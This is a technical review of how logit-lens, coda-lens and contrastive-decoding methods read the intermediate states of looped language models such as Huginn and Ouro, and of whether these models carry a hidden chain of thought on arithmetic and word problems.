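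Within each iteration, the probability peaked after the last core block. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that, on arithmetic questions, the logit lens decodes the first three core blocks into numbers and the fourth into unrelated words. The results could both be right, because Lu and colleagues read only the last token of each prompt, whereas Wang and Reid averaged over every position in eight chats. Even so, a good average on ordinary prose doesn't show that the lens works on answers to arithmetic questions.

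### Accuracy within each iteration

Blayney and colleagues tested the lens on multiple-choice questions to see how readability changes from layer to layer. Their main results use ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They appended each answer option to its question, ran the combined text through the frozen model, and recorded the state after every virtual layer. At each layer, they decoded the states, summed the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, and chose the option with the highest total. They kept only questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

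This is a weaker test of the lens than top-1 agreement. The correct answer only has to score higher than three alternatives, not the whole vocabulary, so a state can do well even when its top token is nonsense. Adding log-probabilities also tends to favour short options, because every extra token lowers the total.

The lens's accuracy generally increased towards the end of the block stack, as it does in ordinary transformers. In later iterations of the smaller Ouro model, however, accuracy started high, fell in the early layers and recovered by the end of the iteration. Blayney and colleagues call the fall "detokenization". The previous iteration leaves the state in a form close to a next-token prediction, and the early layers take it out of that form before the next round of processing.

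The dip may not mean that the model forgets the answer. Linear probes trained to pick the correct option from states averaged over all tokens were most accurate in the middle layers, so information about the correct answer was easiest for them to extract before the output head reached its best accuracy. The probes learned from labelled answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the lens's.

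The weights also support this. Some neurons in a transformer mainly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, and they are usually near the output. In most of the looped models, Blayney and colleagues found them in the coda, which runs once. Ouro has no coda, so these neurons are in its repeated blocks and run in every iteration. Each pass through Ouro therefore ends by turning the state into a prediction, and the next pass has to begin by undoing that.

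The team also computed the entropy of the decoded distributions, which falls as a prediction becomes more certain. In the looped models, entropy did not meaningfully decrease from one iteration to the next. Together with the shrinking KL divergence in the larger Ouro, this suggests that later iterations may change which tokens are most probable more than they change the certainty of the prediction. This differs slightly from the simplest version of refinement, in which the token that leads early steadily gains probability.

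### States are readable where training made them so

Wang and Reid attribute the difference between the models to where training applied the output head. Ouro's deep supervision applied it only at the loop ends. The lens works well there but fails in the layers between them. After Ouro's developers fine-tuned the model on millions of reasoning examples, top-1 agreement at the loop ends was still 62% to 90%.

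Wang and Reid suggest that training Huginn with a random number of iterations acted as implicit deep supervision and kept its states weakly decodable at every depth. Readable states therefore don't prove that a model's developers trained its intermediate predictions directly.

The account is stronger for Ouro than for Huginn. Huginn's output head never received a core state directly during training, because two coda blocks always came between them, and no run stopped after the first, second or third core block. Random depth gives a good reason to expect the state at the end of an iteration to suit the coda, but only an indirect reason to expect it to suit the unembedding matrix alone. The peak after the last core block fits this explanation, but Lu and colleagues' finding that the fourth block is unreadable does not. Ouro and Huginn also differ in input injection, size and training data,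 so a proper test would train two otherwise identical looped models, one with a loss at every iteration and one without, and compare their readings.

Training can shape the readings even more directly. Le and colleagues describe RELAY, a method that trains successive states of a looped model to predict the successive steps of a written solution. If a lens decoded 6 and then 7 from such a model, it would be recovering a sequence that the developers had trained into the states. The same reading from Huginn would be much more surprising, because its training included no such labels for its states.

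This affects how to read any curve of lens accuracy against depth. Accuracy may jump at the end of an Ouro iteration only because the state has moved into a format the output head can decode, with the answer already present several blocks earlier. This is another reason to compare the same block across iterations. For Huginn, it also makes sense to decode with the layers that sat between the loop and the output head during training.

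## The coda lens: decoding a state with the model's last layers

On Huginn, the coda lens restores the two coda blocks that the logit lens skips. In Lu and colleagues' definition, the researcher normalises the state $s$, runs the coda $C$, normalises again and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W$:

$$z = \text{Norm}\big(C(\text{Norm}(s))\big)\,W$$

The coda lens gives one logit per vocabulary token, as the logit lens does. Both normalisation steps follow Huginn's own code. On Parcae, the model's linear map has to come before the coda. The lens doesn't apply to Ouro.

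The coda contains attention, so it needs the states of all positions in the text from the same virtual layer. The researcher runs the coda over the whole sequence and keeps the logits for the position of interest, usually the last.

Using a model's own layers as the decoder predates Huginn. *DecoderLens* (2023) applied the method to encoder-decoder transformers, in which one stack of layers encodes the input and another generates the output. It took the states from an intermediate encoder layer, normalised them and used the entire decoder to generate text from them.

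### Where in the loop the state comes from

At the end of the last iteration, the coda lens repeats the model's own final steps, so the reading is the model's actual output.

The coda lens reading at the end of an earlier iteration is the next-token prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there. This is true of Huginn because a shorter run from the same noise goes through the same states and passes the last one to the same coda. But it holds for only one token at a time. A model that stopped after eight iterations for every token would also have generated the earlier words of its answer that way, and one different word could have changed everything after it.

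How well the coda can decode an earlier state depends on training. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes several arrangements. A fixed-depth model passes only its last state to the coda, so earlier states are unfamiliar inputs. A per-step loss scores the prediction decoded from every iteration. A mixture loss scores only the prediction decoded from an average of all iterations' states, weighted by the probability of stopping at each. The coda then learns to decode these averages and may decode a single iteration's state less well. Huginn was trained at random depths, so its coda received end-of-iteration states from many points in the loop.

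For some models, "stopping there" is ambiguous. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests Looped-Qwen3, which repeats four middle layers of the ordinary model Qwen3-4B eight times without retraining them. Each repetition moves the state an eighth of the way toward the layers' output, whereas a model set up for four repetitions would move it a quarter of the way. A reading after the fourth repetition therefore shows what the eight-repetition model would predict if cut short, which may differ from what a four-repetition model would predict.

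Applying the coda lens in the middle of an iteration gives the coda a kind of input it never received in training. On Lu and colleagues' arithmetic questions, the coda lens decoded the states after the first core block of iteration 16 into words such as "answer" and "answering", although the logit lens found digits in the same states. The words may reflect something in the states, or the coda may just produce them when its input has the wrong format.

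Ouro's output head has the same problem inside an iteration. Liu and colleagues measured this using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Inside the smaller model's iterations, the decoded prediction was on average 0.57 to 0.84 bits from the final one, and it was no closer in the last iteration than in the first. At the end of the third iteration, it was only 0.013 bits away. The coda lens is therefore safest to use on Huginn after the fourth core block, where each iteration ends.

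### How much the coda computes itself

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in one state, but the coda is a small transformer, so its feed-forward networks can combine pieces of information and its attention can fetch more from other positions. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, the state at the last token might hold only the intermediate result, 6. The coda could then fetch the 1 from the position where it appears, add it to the 6 and output 7. A researcher would conclude that the state held the final answer one step earlier than it did.

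The coda lens could also make the opposite error, showing a final answer too early and hiding the step that led to it. The coda was trained to predict the 7, so it may use a 6 in the state to compute the 7 instead of outputting the 6.

One advantage of the coda over a probe is that its weights are frozen and weren't trained on the researcher's labels, so it can't learn to find the value the researcher is looking for. Whatever it adds at the end of the last iteration is also part of the model's normal computation. The coda's contribution therefore belongs in a reading of what the model would answer after eight iterations, but it is a problem when the researcher wants to know what the state itself contained.

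The problem grows with the size of the coda. Huginn's coda has two blocks, and the larger Parcae model's has eight. In Looped-Qwen3, 17 of the original model's 36 layers come after the loop, so decoding a state means running almost half of the original model's layers.

Huginn's coda has only two blocks, but it changes the state enough that readability jumped after it in Wang and Reid's chat prompts. Huginn starts from random noise, and its first iteration is mostly spent removing it. Liu and colleagues concluded that the coda and output head remove the noise that is left. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 0.58 points when they combined the first and last states before the coda, but rose when they decoded both states first and combined the logits. The coda lens therefore shows a cleaned-up version of an early state.

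However, the coda doesn't seem able to answer questions without the loop. After one iteration, the coda lens gave the same top five tokens for all three example questions that Lu and colleagues printed: "-", "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The". By iteration 8, the top five were all digits. Liu and colleagues used the reading from each iteration to score the options in ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions than ARC-Easy. Huginn chose correctly 22.8% of the time after one iteration, which is about chance, and 37.5% after 32. If the coda could work out the answers from the text alone, it should have done better at the start, unless the leftover noise interfered. The coda may still carry out the last step of a calculation that the loop has nearly finished.

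#### Controls

One control would be to run the coda on the prelude's output, which encodes the question before the first iteration. Lu and colleagues included the prelude states when they plotted the rank of the predicted token for 100 arithmetic questions, but not as a baseline. If the answer ranked as high there as it did several iterations later, the loop would have contributed little to that ranking. A poor ranking would be less informative, because the prelude's output may be in a format the coda can't decode.

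Two further controls are proposals, not published experiments. The first replaces the state at the last token with the state from an unrelated question at the same iteration, and leaves the other positions unchanged. If the coda lens gives the unrelated question's answer, that answer was in the replacement state. If it still gives the original answer, the coda must get the answer, or the numbers needed to calculate it, from elsewhere in the text.

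The other proposal is to block the coda's attention to earlier positions. If the coda still produced the answer, the answer would have to come from the last token's state, though the feed-forward networks could still have finished the calculation. Failure to produce it would prove little, since the coda never ran without this attention in training.

### Eight models, read at every iteration

Olszowiec and colleagues' comparison of eight looped models relies on end-of-iteration readings of this kind, which they argue need no approximation.

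Four of the models are the base and "Thinking" versions of both sizes of Ouro; the Thinking versions are tuned for written reasoning. The others are Huginn, Parcae, Rec-OLMo (a retrofitted OLMo), and LoopUS (a looped conversion of Qwen3-1.7B). The prompt sets, each with 150 to 300 prompts, cover competition mathematics, GSM8K, short sums, a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and questions about a passage of text.

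For each answer token, the team found the *decision iteration*, the first iteration from which the top token stays the same until the end. They excluded the questions about a passage from this measurement. For prompt tokens, they measured accuracy. In the table, "best" is the average of each set's highest accuracy, at whichever iteration it occurred.

| Model | Iterations run | Answer tokens decided at iteration 1 | Prompt accuracy: first, best, last |
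|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 80% | 0.534, 0.605, 0.580 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 76% | 0.484, 0.505, 0.463 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 0.561, 0.604, 0.602 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 85% | 0.476, 0.486, 0.452 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 88% | 0.368, 0.404, 0.402 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 0.437, 0.455, 0.453 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 33% | 0.240, 0.421, 0.420 |
| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 0.454, 0.622, 0.620 |

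#### When the answer is decided

In six of the models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens are fixed after one iteration. But 73% to 88% of the total change in their decoded distributions comes later, and the top token's lead keeps growing. The later iterations seem to strengthen a prediction the model has already made.

Huginn is the exception. Only a third of its answer tokens are decided at the first iteration, and the share doesn't reach 90% until between iterations 8 and 11, depending on the prompts. Its top token changes about 1.5 times per answer token. LoopUS also starts at 33%, but it jumps to 96% at the second iteration. Its accuracy on prompt tokens jumps at the same time, so its first state may just be in a format that the output layers can't decode well, even though it comes from the end of an iteration.

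The high averages don't rule out hidden steps. Many tokens in an answer are easy to predict from the text before them, and the models could write out their working, which makes later tokens even easier to predict. A few difficult tokens, such as the result of a multiplication, hardly affect the average.

Liu and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, where every question requires a choice, look quite different. On 40% of the questions, the smaller Ouro favoured a different option after its first iteration than after its last. Its accuracy rose from 39% after one iteration to 55% after two and 60% after both three and four. So most tokens need only one iteration, but later iterations can matter a great deal for the tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

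Olszowiec and colleagues found that the top token changed about as often on hard competition mathematics problems as on easy ones. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels in every model. The only visible trend was in Huginn on short sums, where changes rose from 1.3 per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers. Here too, averaging over all answer tokens could hide a larger effect on a few of them.

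#### Which iteration predicts best

Base Ouro predicts prompt text best near its trained depth. The larger Ouro model peaked at iteration 4 on all five sets, and the smaller one peaked at iteration 3 or 4. Huginn gained 17 percentage points over its 16 iterations and reached 95% of that improvement by iteration 8 to 10. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained two to four points early, then levelled off.

Averaged over the five sets, both Thinking models were less accurate after six iterations than after one. Their loops turned more correct predictions into wrong ones than wrong predictions into correct ones (9.1% versus 7.0% of tokens for the smaller model). Olszowiec and colleagues say that these models get worse with every iteration, but their detailed results are more mixed. The smaller model was most accurate at iteration 5 on GSM8K and on the questions about a passage, and the larger one was most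 accurate at iteration 4 on the passage questions.

Predicting the wording of a question is also a different task from solving it, and it isn't what the reasoning training was for. These results therefore don't show that a Thinking model would solve more problems if it stopped early. Olszowiec and colleagues leave it to future work to test the answers that models generate with fewer iterations.

For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, the correct token ranked first at some iteration but not at the last, so the earlier readings contain useful information. Simple voting doesn't recover it, since a majority vote over the iterations never beat the best single iteration.

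### Using an early reading to correct the last one

Contrastive decoding is another way to use that information. It normally compares a strong language model with a weaker one and favours tokens that the strong model rates much more highly than the weak one does. A looped model can provide both, with an early iteration as the weak model. Two groups developed this idea independently in 2026, and both called it LoopCD.

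Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, score each candidate token $v$ as

$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{last}}(v) - \lambda \log p_{\text{early}}(v)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the early prediction counts against a token. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the final top token's probability are eligible, which excludes implausible tokens that would score well only because the early iteration gave them even lower probability.

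Suppose a model is about to write a plus or a minus sign. An early iteration gives plus 70% and minus 20%, and the last gives plus 45% and minus 40%. With $\lambda = 0.3$, plus scores −0.69 and minus scores −0.43, so the model writes a minus. Plus was still more likely at the last iteration, but its lead had shrunk, and the formula extends that shift toward minus. In a similar example from Yu and colleagues, Huginn was asked about a temperature that fell by 8 degrees from 2. It normally wrote 2 + 8 = 10, but with LoopCD it wrote 2 − 8 = −6.

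On GSM8K, the method raised Huginn's accuracy from 33.2% to 36.6% and the smaller Ouro's from 78.7% to 81.1%, using the best settings found for each benchmark. With one setting per model for all benchmarks, the gains were 3.2 and 1.1 points. When the team replaced the early prediction with one decoded from the final state plus random noise, as a control, Huginn's accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points. This suggests that the early prediction contributes useful information that adding noise to the final state doesn't provide.

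Most of LoopCD's benefit came from a minority of tokens. Yu and colleagues call a token "hard" if its lead over the highest-scoring alternative was more than 1.5 logits larger at some earlier iteration than at the last one. About 11% of the tokens Huginn generated on GSM8K were hard, and many of these were numbers or arithmetic operators. Applying LoopCD only to hard tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 points when it was applied only to the other tokens. This fits the idea that averaging over whole answers obscures where the loop matters most.

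The method can also spoil correct answers. In one case Huginn should have written 43 × 3 = 129. Both iterations favoured the 2, but the early one favoured it slightly more, so the penalty lowered the 2's score below the comma's and Huginn wrote 1,293 instead.

Liu and colleagues' version runs an early state through the coda and output head, then extrapolates from its logits:

$$z' = z_{\text{last}} + \omega\,(z_{\text{last}} - z_{\text{early}})$$

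Apart from the restriction on eligible tokens, this ranks tokens in the same order as Yu and colleagues' formula when $\lambda = \omega/(1+\omega)$. Yu and colleagues got their best results on Huginn from around iteration 8 of 32, though they didn't try the first few. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the first iteration worked best, adding 3.1 points on ARC-Challenge compared with 0.2 for iteration 16.

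Subtracting that first reading probably helped by removing some of the model's bias towards options it favours before it has processed the question properly. The reading can't have helped by containing a partly worked-out answer, because on its own it was no better than guessing. A gain from LoopCD is therefore weak evidence that early iterations contain reasoning steps.

Liu and colleagues' results also make the decline in the Thinking models look less worrying. Their method moves the prediction further away from the first iteration, and it raised the larger Thinking model's success rate on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 62% to 73%, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. The later iterations therefore seem to improve problem-solving, even if they make the model worse at predicting the wording of a prompt. Liu and colleagues also stopped at the model's trained depth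 of four iterations, while Olszowiec and colleagues continued to six.

Liu and colleagues' method doesn't always improve accuracy. With a fixed $\omega$, it lowered Huginn's GSM8K score by 1.3 points at 32 iterations and Looped-Qwen3's success rate on AIME 2024 from 65% to 62%. When they took the early prediction from inside Ouro's last iteration instead of from the end of the first, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by as much as 21 points in the smaller Ouro model and 25 in the larger one.

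## Looking for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues presented Huginn as a model that reasons "in latent space" before it produces a token. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens and the coda lens to check whether that reasoning consists of steps a person would recognise. They chose arithmetic because its intermediate results, such as the 17 in (9 + 8) * 2, are known in advance.

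Each problem combined three one-digit numbers with two operations. The prompt asked for only the answer and gave four examples without intermediate steps. Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 iterations and read the state at the last token. Huginn solved only 19% of the problems, which makes it an awkward model in which to look for a hidden chain of thought.

### Two lenses, opposite readings

In the first experiment, Lu and colleagues took 100 questions and followed the rank of the token that Huginn eventually predicted through every virtual layer. Under both lenses, the rank swung up and down within each iteration. The logit lens ranked the token well after the first three core blocks and badly after the fourth. The coda lens did nearly the reverse. For one of their example questions, these were the top five tokens at iteration 16:

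| Core block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, 1, None, a space | answering, answer, optics, spa, tweets |
| Second | 3, 2, 5, a space, 1 | answer, answering, Answer, radicals, answers |
| Third | 2, 3, 8, 1, 5 | 8, Answer, 4, 9, 1 |
| Fourth | optics, decor, doctors, po, chores | 1, 8, -, 2, 6 |

The reversal isn't complete, because both lenses decode mostly digits after the third block. It also appears only in later iterations. At iteration 1, neither lens decodes numbers after any block. The logit lens gives spaces and formatting marks after the first three blocks. After the fourth, it gives almost the same words, including "heavier", "colleges" and "coloured", for all three example questions, so its output contains almost no information about the individual question.

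Lu and colleagues concluded that how readable a state is depends heavily on both the block and the decoder. The coda lens works best on the fourth block because the coda only received that block's output during Huginn's training. It is harder to explain why the logit lens works better on the first three blocks, since nothing obvious in training would make the unembedding matrix suit them better than the fourth.

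The digits may be left over from the question. Huginn uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a state that still resembles the encoded question may decode to tokens from the question. Input injection supplies that encoding just before the first core block of every iteration. The fourth block might then convert the state into the format the coda takes as input, which would make the digits disappear from the logit lens's output.

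The three example questions are at least compatible with this. At the end of the last iteration, the coda lens gives the model's prediction, which was 1 for the first question and 6 for the other two. One block earlier, the logit lens's top tokens were 2, 3 and 5 respectively, each a number other than the model's prediction. A simple test would compare questions such as (2 * 3) + 1 and (3 + 3) + 1, which share an intermediate result and an answer but not their operands. If the decoded digits changed with the operands, they would be poor evidence of calculation.

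### The dispute over the fourth block

Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens was weakest after the fourth block, but Wang and Reid found that the probability of the emitted token peaked there. Wang and Reid cite the earlier study's finding that the two lenses disagree, but they don't discuss the contradiction about the fourth block.

The difference in tasks may explain part of it, since most of the tokens in Wang and Reid's chats were ordinary words. In one reply, Huginn described a stadium "pulsating with the", and in iteration 15 the logit lens gave the next word, "excitement", a probability of 6%. Such words could be weakly readable after the fourth block even if digits are not. The average probability was under 5% even at its peak, so the lens could fail completely at many positions, perhaps including the last token of a short sum.

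This explains why the fourth block might be unreadable on sums, but not why the first three do better. Digits left over from the question would improve their results. There are only ten digits, so any state that decodes to digits will give the predicted digit a good rank, whether or not the model has started to calculate. In prose, the next word is ranked against thousands of others, so leftover words would not help in the same way. On this account, Lu and colleagues' lens did best where the state was closest to the question, while Wang and Reid's did best where it was closest to the prediction.

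Normalisation is another candidate, because Huginn treats the fourth block differently from the others. Every block ends with its own normalisation step, but Geiping and colleagues added a further RMSNorm at the end of the core, and the model uses the same step again before unembedding. RMSNorm's division by a single number can't change the order of the decoded tokens, but its learned weight $g_i$ for each entry $s_i$ can. Up to a common scale, the logit of token $j$ depends on where the researcher records the state:

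$$\text{before the extra step: } \sum_i g_i\, s_i\, W_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{after it: } \sum_i g_i^2\, s_i\, W_{ij}$$

In the second case, the lens applies the same weights twice, so an entry with a weight of 3 is multiplied by 9. Only the fourth block's output goes through the extra step, so a difference in how the two teams handled that step would affect readings at that block but not at the other three.

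The published formulas show no sign of such a difference. Lu and colleagues' coda lens normalises the state before running the coda, which implies that they recorded it before the extra step. Wang and Reid write their readout as "unembed(h)", without specifying a normalisation. However, they checked that their last recorded state reproduced the model's own logits exactly, which it could do only if the final normalisation had been applied somewhere. Comparing the two teams' code would be more conclusive.

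A labelling error of one block could also explain the conflict, because it would move Wang and Reid's peak from the fourth block to the third or the first, both of which Lu and colleagues found readable. Lu and colleagues' labels are probably right, since the coda lens works best after the block they label fourth, as expected if that block feeds the coda. Wang and Reid, however, call virtual layer 66 the final coda state, although their numbering rule makes it the first of the two coda blocks. This may just be loose wording, because their check against the model's logits established which layer comes last.

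Blayney and colleagues found that logit-lens accuracy on science questions generally rises towards the end of the block stack, which offers some support for Wang and Reid. But the trend is across several looped models, and Huginn may not follow it. Someone could settle the matter directly by using the same recorder and decoder on both sets of prompts and scoring the last token of each sum separately from the prose. Until then, neither a clear nor a meaningless logit-lens reading after Huginn's fourth block deserves much confidence.

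### A race between 6 and 7

For the main test, Lu and colleagues needed questions whose intermediate and final results could each be tracked as one token. They changed the four examples in the prompt so that all had single-digit answers, and kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. If Huginn works through 2 * 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should rank above 7 among the decoded tokens at first and below it later.

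The main comparison used the logit lens after the third core block and the coda lens after the fourth, where each lens seemed to work. Lu and colleagues also plotted the remaining blocks and included random tokens as a baseline. The intermediate and final tokens rose together, apart from a reversal near the sixth iteration. There was no clear period in which the intermediate result had appeared but the final one had not.

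That is weaker evidence against hidden steps than it may seem, because averaging over questions can blur steps that come at different iterations. Suppose that each of ten questions goes through such a step. Before a question reaches its step, both of its tokens rank about 1,000th. During the step, the intermediate token ranks first and the final one tenth. Afterwards, the final token ranks first and the intermediate one second. Halfway through the run, the average might look like this:

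| Questions | Rank of intermediate token | Rank of final token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 before their step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in its step | 1 | 10 |
| 4 after their step | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 10 | 500.9 | 501.4 |

Those two averages would look the same on a plot, and both would keep falling as more questions reached their step. The two tokens would seem to arrive together, even though the intermediate result comes before the answer in every question in this invented example. Timing probably varies across real questions too, as it did for the answer tokens that Olszowiec and colleagues followed in Huginn, although those tokens came from longer answers as well as short sums.

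The example also shows a problem with using ranks over the whole vocabulary. Most of the change in rank comes from the state starting to decode to digits, which raises all ten digits together, including 6 and 7. After that, only the order of the digits shows whether the model has computed 6, and their ranks differ by a few places at most. A random token is therefore a demanding baseline only if it is also a digit.

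The answers to the prompt's four examples were 7, 6, 7 and 5, so both 6 and 7 had just appeared as answers when Huginn reached 2 * 3 + 1. An early rise in either digit could come from copying those answers.

In these curves, only the reversal near the sixth iteration might mark a transition between the intermediate and final results. It occurs while many of Huginn's predictions are still changing. But an average can't show whether the reversal happened on most of the 67 questions or came from a few with extreme ranks. A better analysis would check, for each question, whether the intermediate digit ever ranked above the final one, and compare how often that happened with how often an unrelated digit ranked above the final one.

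Timing could hide a step even in a single question. Each curve has only one reading per iteration, and an iteration runs four blocks, so the model could compute both the 6 and the 7 between two readings. On a two-step factual question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid found that "Tokyo" already ranked first under the Jacobian lens by the second or third iteration. If the model did sums as quickly, there would be hardly any readings in which to see the steps appear in order. But digits took several iterations to appear, which suggests that sums may be slower.

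### Other places and forms to look for

The rank test also assumes that the intermediate result would appear at the last token of the prompt. In 2 * 3 + 1, the model can compute the product as soon as it has read the 3. The state at the 3 cannot contain the final answer, because attention there cannot reach the later + 1, so it is the natural place to look for a 6 without a 7. At the last token, the model might then use attention to retrieve the 6 and add 1 without the 6 ever being readable in that token's state.

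Merin found a case of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer. The model had to name the capital of the country where a given city is located, so it needed the country but never wrote it. At the last token, a probe could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, yet replacing the entire state there didn't change the answer. The model used the country earlier, at the end of the city's name. Swapping in another country's representation there produced that country's capital 79 percentage points more often than a random change did.

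Looped models may not store running totals in the same way. Merin also tested sums of three numbers in the smaller Ouro model and found no running total of the first two before the model had read the third. That result favours Lu and colleagues' conclusion, though it comes from a different model.

Searching for a single digit token can also miss an intermediate result that the model represents as a word. Ouro's state for 47 + 38, for example, decoded to "eighty". The model may also compute a different intermediate result from the one the researcher expects. One of the prompt's examples, (5 + 1) + 1, is written with 6 as the intermediate result, but a model could add the two 1s first and get the same answer from 5 + 2.

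Huginn might also represent numbers in a form that neither lens can read. Geiping and colleagues plotted the states of individual tokens across iterations, along the directions in which the states varied most. Many states settled at a point, but some moved in orbits, including the state of the 3 in a word problem about a 3-egg omelette. Geiping and colleagues compare such orbits to the periodic patterns that researchers have found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic.

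If Huginn encoded a number as a position on a circle, a lens with fixed output directions could decode the same number differently as the state moved around the circle. The evidence for such an encoding is weak, because the plots show selected examples and orbits also appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks". Blayney and colleagues report that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point, so orbits can't be Huginn's usual way of storing information.

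Selecting correct answers only partly addresses the model's low accuracy. Guessing a digit at random would give the right answer to a tenth of questions with single-digit answers, and the examples in the prompt could raise that rate. Some of the 67 correct answers may therefore be lucky guesses with no intermediate result to find, which would weaken any trace left by the others. The 19% score isn't enough to tell how many were guesses, because it also covers problems with negative and two-digit answers.

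Lu and colleagues' conclusion allows for much of this. They report "limited evidence of interpretable latent CoT" (chain of thought), which refers to steps their lenses could read. Their experiment makes it unlikely that Huginn clearly predicts 6, holds that prediction for several iterations on most questions and then replaces it with 7. It is much weaker evidence against steps that are brief, happen at another token or use a different format.

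### More iterations on word problems

The third experiment avoids these difficulties because it doesn't decode any states. If Huginn can reason in its loop, more iterations should help it solve problems without written steps. Lu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with eight example problems in the prompt, each followed only by its answer. Accuracy rose from 3.11% with 4 iterations to 4.93% with 32. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, those percentages correspond to 41 and 65 correct answers.

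Written steps made a much larger difference. For comparison, Lu and colleagues cite Geiping and colleagues' scores with written steps, which were 24.87% when the answer had to be in a set format and 38.13% when other forms were accepted. Lu and colleagues' table lists these scores at 64 iterations, but Geiping and colleagues reported them at 32. The correction makes the gap slightly more striking, since the model used no more iterations per token with written steps than without them.

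Huginn does more computation when it writes out a solution. At 32 iterations per token, a 100-token solution gets 3,200 iterations, while a one-token answer gets 32. Writing also lets Huginn store each result as text and read it back exactly. The comparison shows that the loop doesn't replace written reasoning on these problems, but the loop may still do some reasoning of its own.

*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that extra iterations can greatly improve Huginn's accuracy on the same test. Accuracy rose from 26.7% with 8 iterations to 38.2% with 16, then levelled off at 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. Huginn typically scores this high when it writes out its working. One reading of the two sets of results is that the loop helps with the small calculation behind each written token, but can't link several such calculations together without the text.

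Rising accuracy wouldn't have proved that there were hidden steps either. When the smaller Ouro model answers GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy rises from 6.5% after one iteration to 23% after four, a much larger gain than Huginn's. Merin points out that almost all of the gain comes at the second iteration, where Ouro also improves on benchmarks that involve no arithmetic. The second iteration may just make the model better at prediction in general.

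For monitoring, the word problems are the more informative part of Lu and colleagues' study. Huginn rarely gets the right answer to a word problem without writing out steps, whatever it computes in its loop. The accuracy scores are weak evidence about whether it briefly computes a 6 on the way to a 7.

### A small replication with a late change of answer

In January 2026, von Busch applied both lenses to Huginn in a project for a course run by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. The write-up, *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, reports preliminary findings from a 30-hour research sprint. Von Busch devised the coda lens before learning that another group had already used it. This suggests that the coda is an obvious decoder to try on Huginn, but it isn't evidence that the readings are correct.

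The results come from individual prompts and partly match Lu and colleagues' findings. The coda lens gave readable tokens in the later core blocks, and their probabilities increased sharply after the last block. The plain logit lens gave nothing that von Busch could interpret, whereas Lu and colleagues had decoded digits with it after the first three blocks. In a question about cakes sold in the morning and afternoon, the coda lens decoded the word "adding". This isn't strong evidence that the word describes the operation in progress, because the coda lens also produced "greeting" on Lu and colleagues' sums.

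In the most interesting example, Huginn ran for 32 iterations and correctly answered 732 + 359 with 1091. While the model was predicting the third digit, the coda lens's top token was 0 up to iteration 22 and changed to 9 at iteration 23. The probability of 9 then kept rising until the end of the run. Von Busch calls this kind of change a reasoning progression.

The change in digits looks more like a wrong guess giving way to a right one than a hidden chain of thought. In column addition, the tens digits give 3 + 5 = 8, and the carry from 2 + 9 turns the 8 into a 9, so a hidden chain of thought that followed this method would show 8 before 9. The lens showed 0 instead, which isn't a partial result of the column and happens to repeat the digit Huginn had just written. The model could still have computed the 8 and the carry in a form the lens didn't show. On a logic question about whether a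 dog named Elf is herbivorous, most of the probability similarly settled on the correct answer, "False", over 16 iterations.

BlueDot Impact's write-up includes no interventions and covers too few prompts to show how often such changes occur. The addition example raises a practical concern about Lu and colleagues' larger study, which stopped Huginn at iteration 16 in both lens experiments. If Huginn had stopped there on the addition prompt, it would have written the wrong digit.

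The number of examples in the prompts is another reason those experiments may have stopped too early. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn can use more iterations when the prompt contains more examples. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic prompts contained four examples. Their sums were easier than 732 + 359 and may have needed fewer iterations, but repeating the test of 6 against 7 with 32 iterations would show whether an ordered trace appears later.

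## Interpreting how readings change across iterations

Plotted against depth, a reading may level off, keep drifting, rise and fall within every iteration, or switch to a new top token near the end, as it does from 0 to 9 in von Busch's addition example. Some of these shapes provide little evidence about reasoning because they follow from how the states move around the loop.

### Why a settled loop still rises and falls

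Suppose a core has two blocks and its state is a single number. The first block halves the number and adds 4, and the second subtracts 3. Starting from 10, the states are:

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| After block 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each row settles near one value, but the states in order of execution are 9, 6, 7, 4, 6, 3 and eventually alternate between values close to 5 and 2.

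Blayney and colleagues prove that when a whole core reaches a fixed point, every block in it reaches one too. Let $B_1$ to $B_k$ be the blocks, and let $X'$ be a set of states, one per token position, that a full iteration leaves unchanged:

$$B_k(\dots B_2(B_1(X'))\dots) = X'$$

Apply $B_1$ to both sides and write $Y'$ for $B_1(X')$:

$$B_1(B_k(\dots B_2(Y')\dots)) = Y'$$

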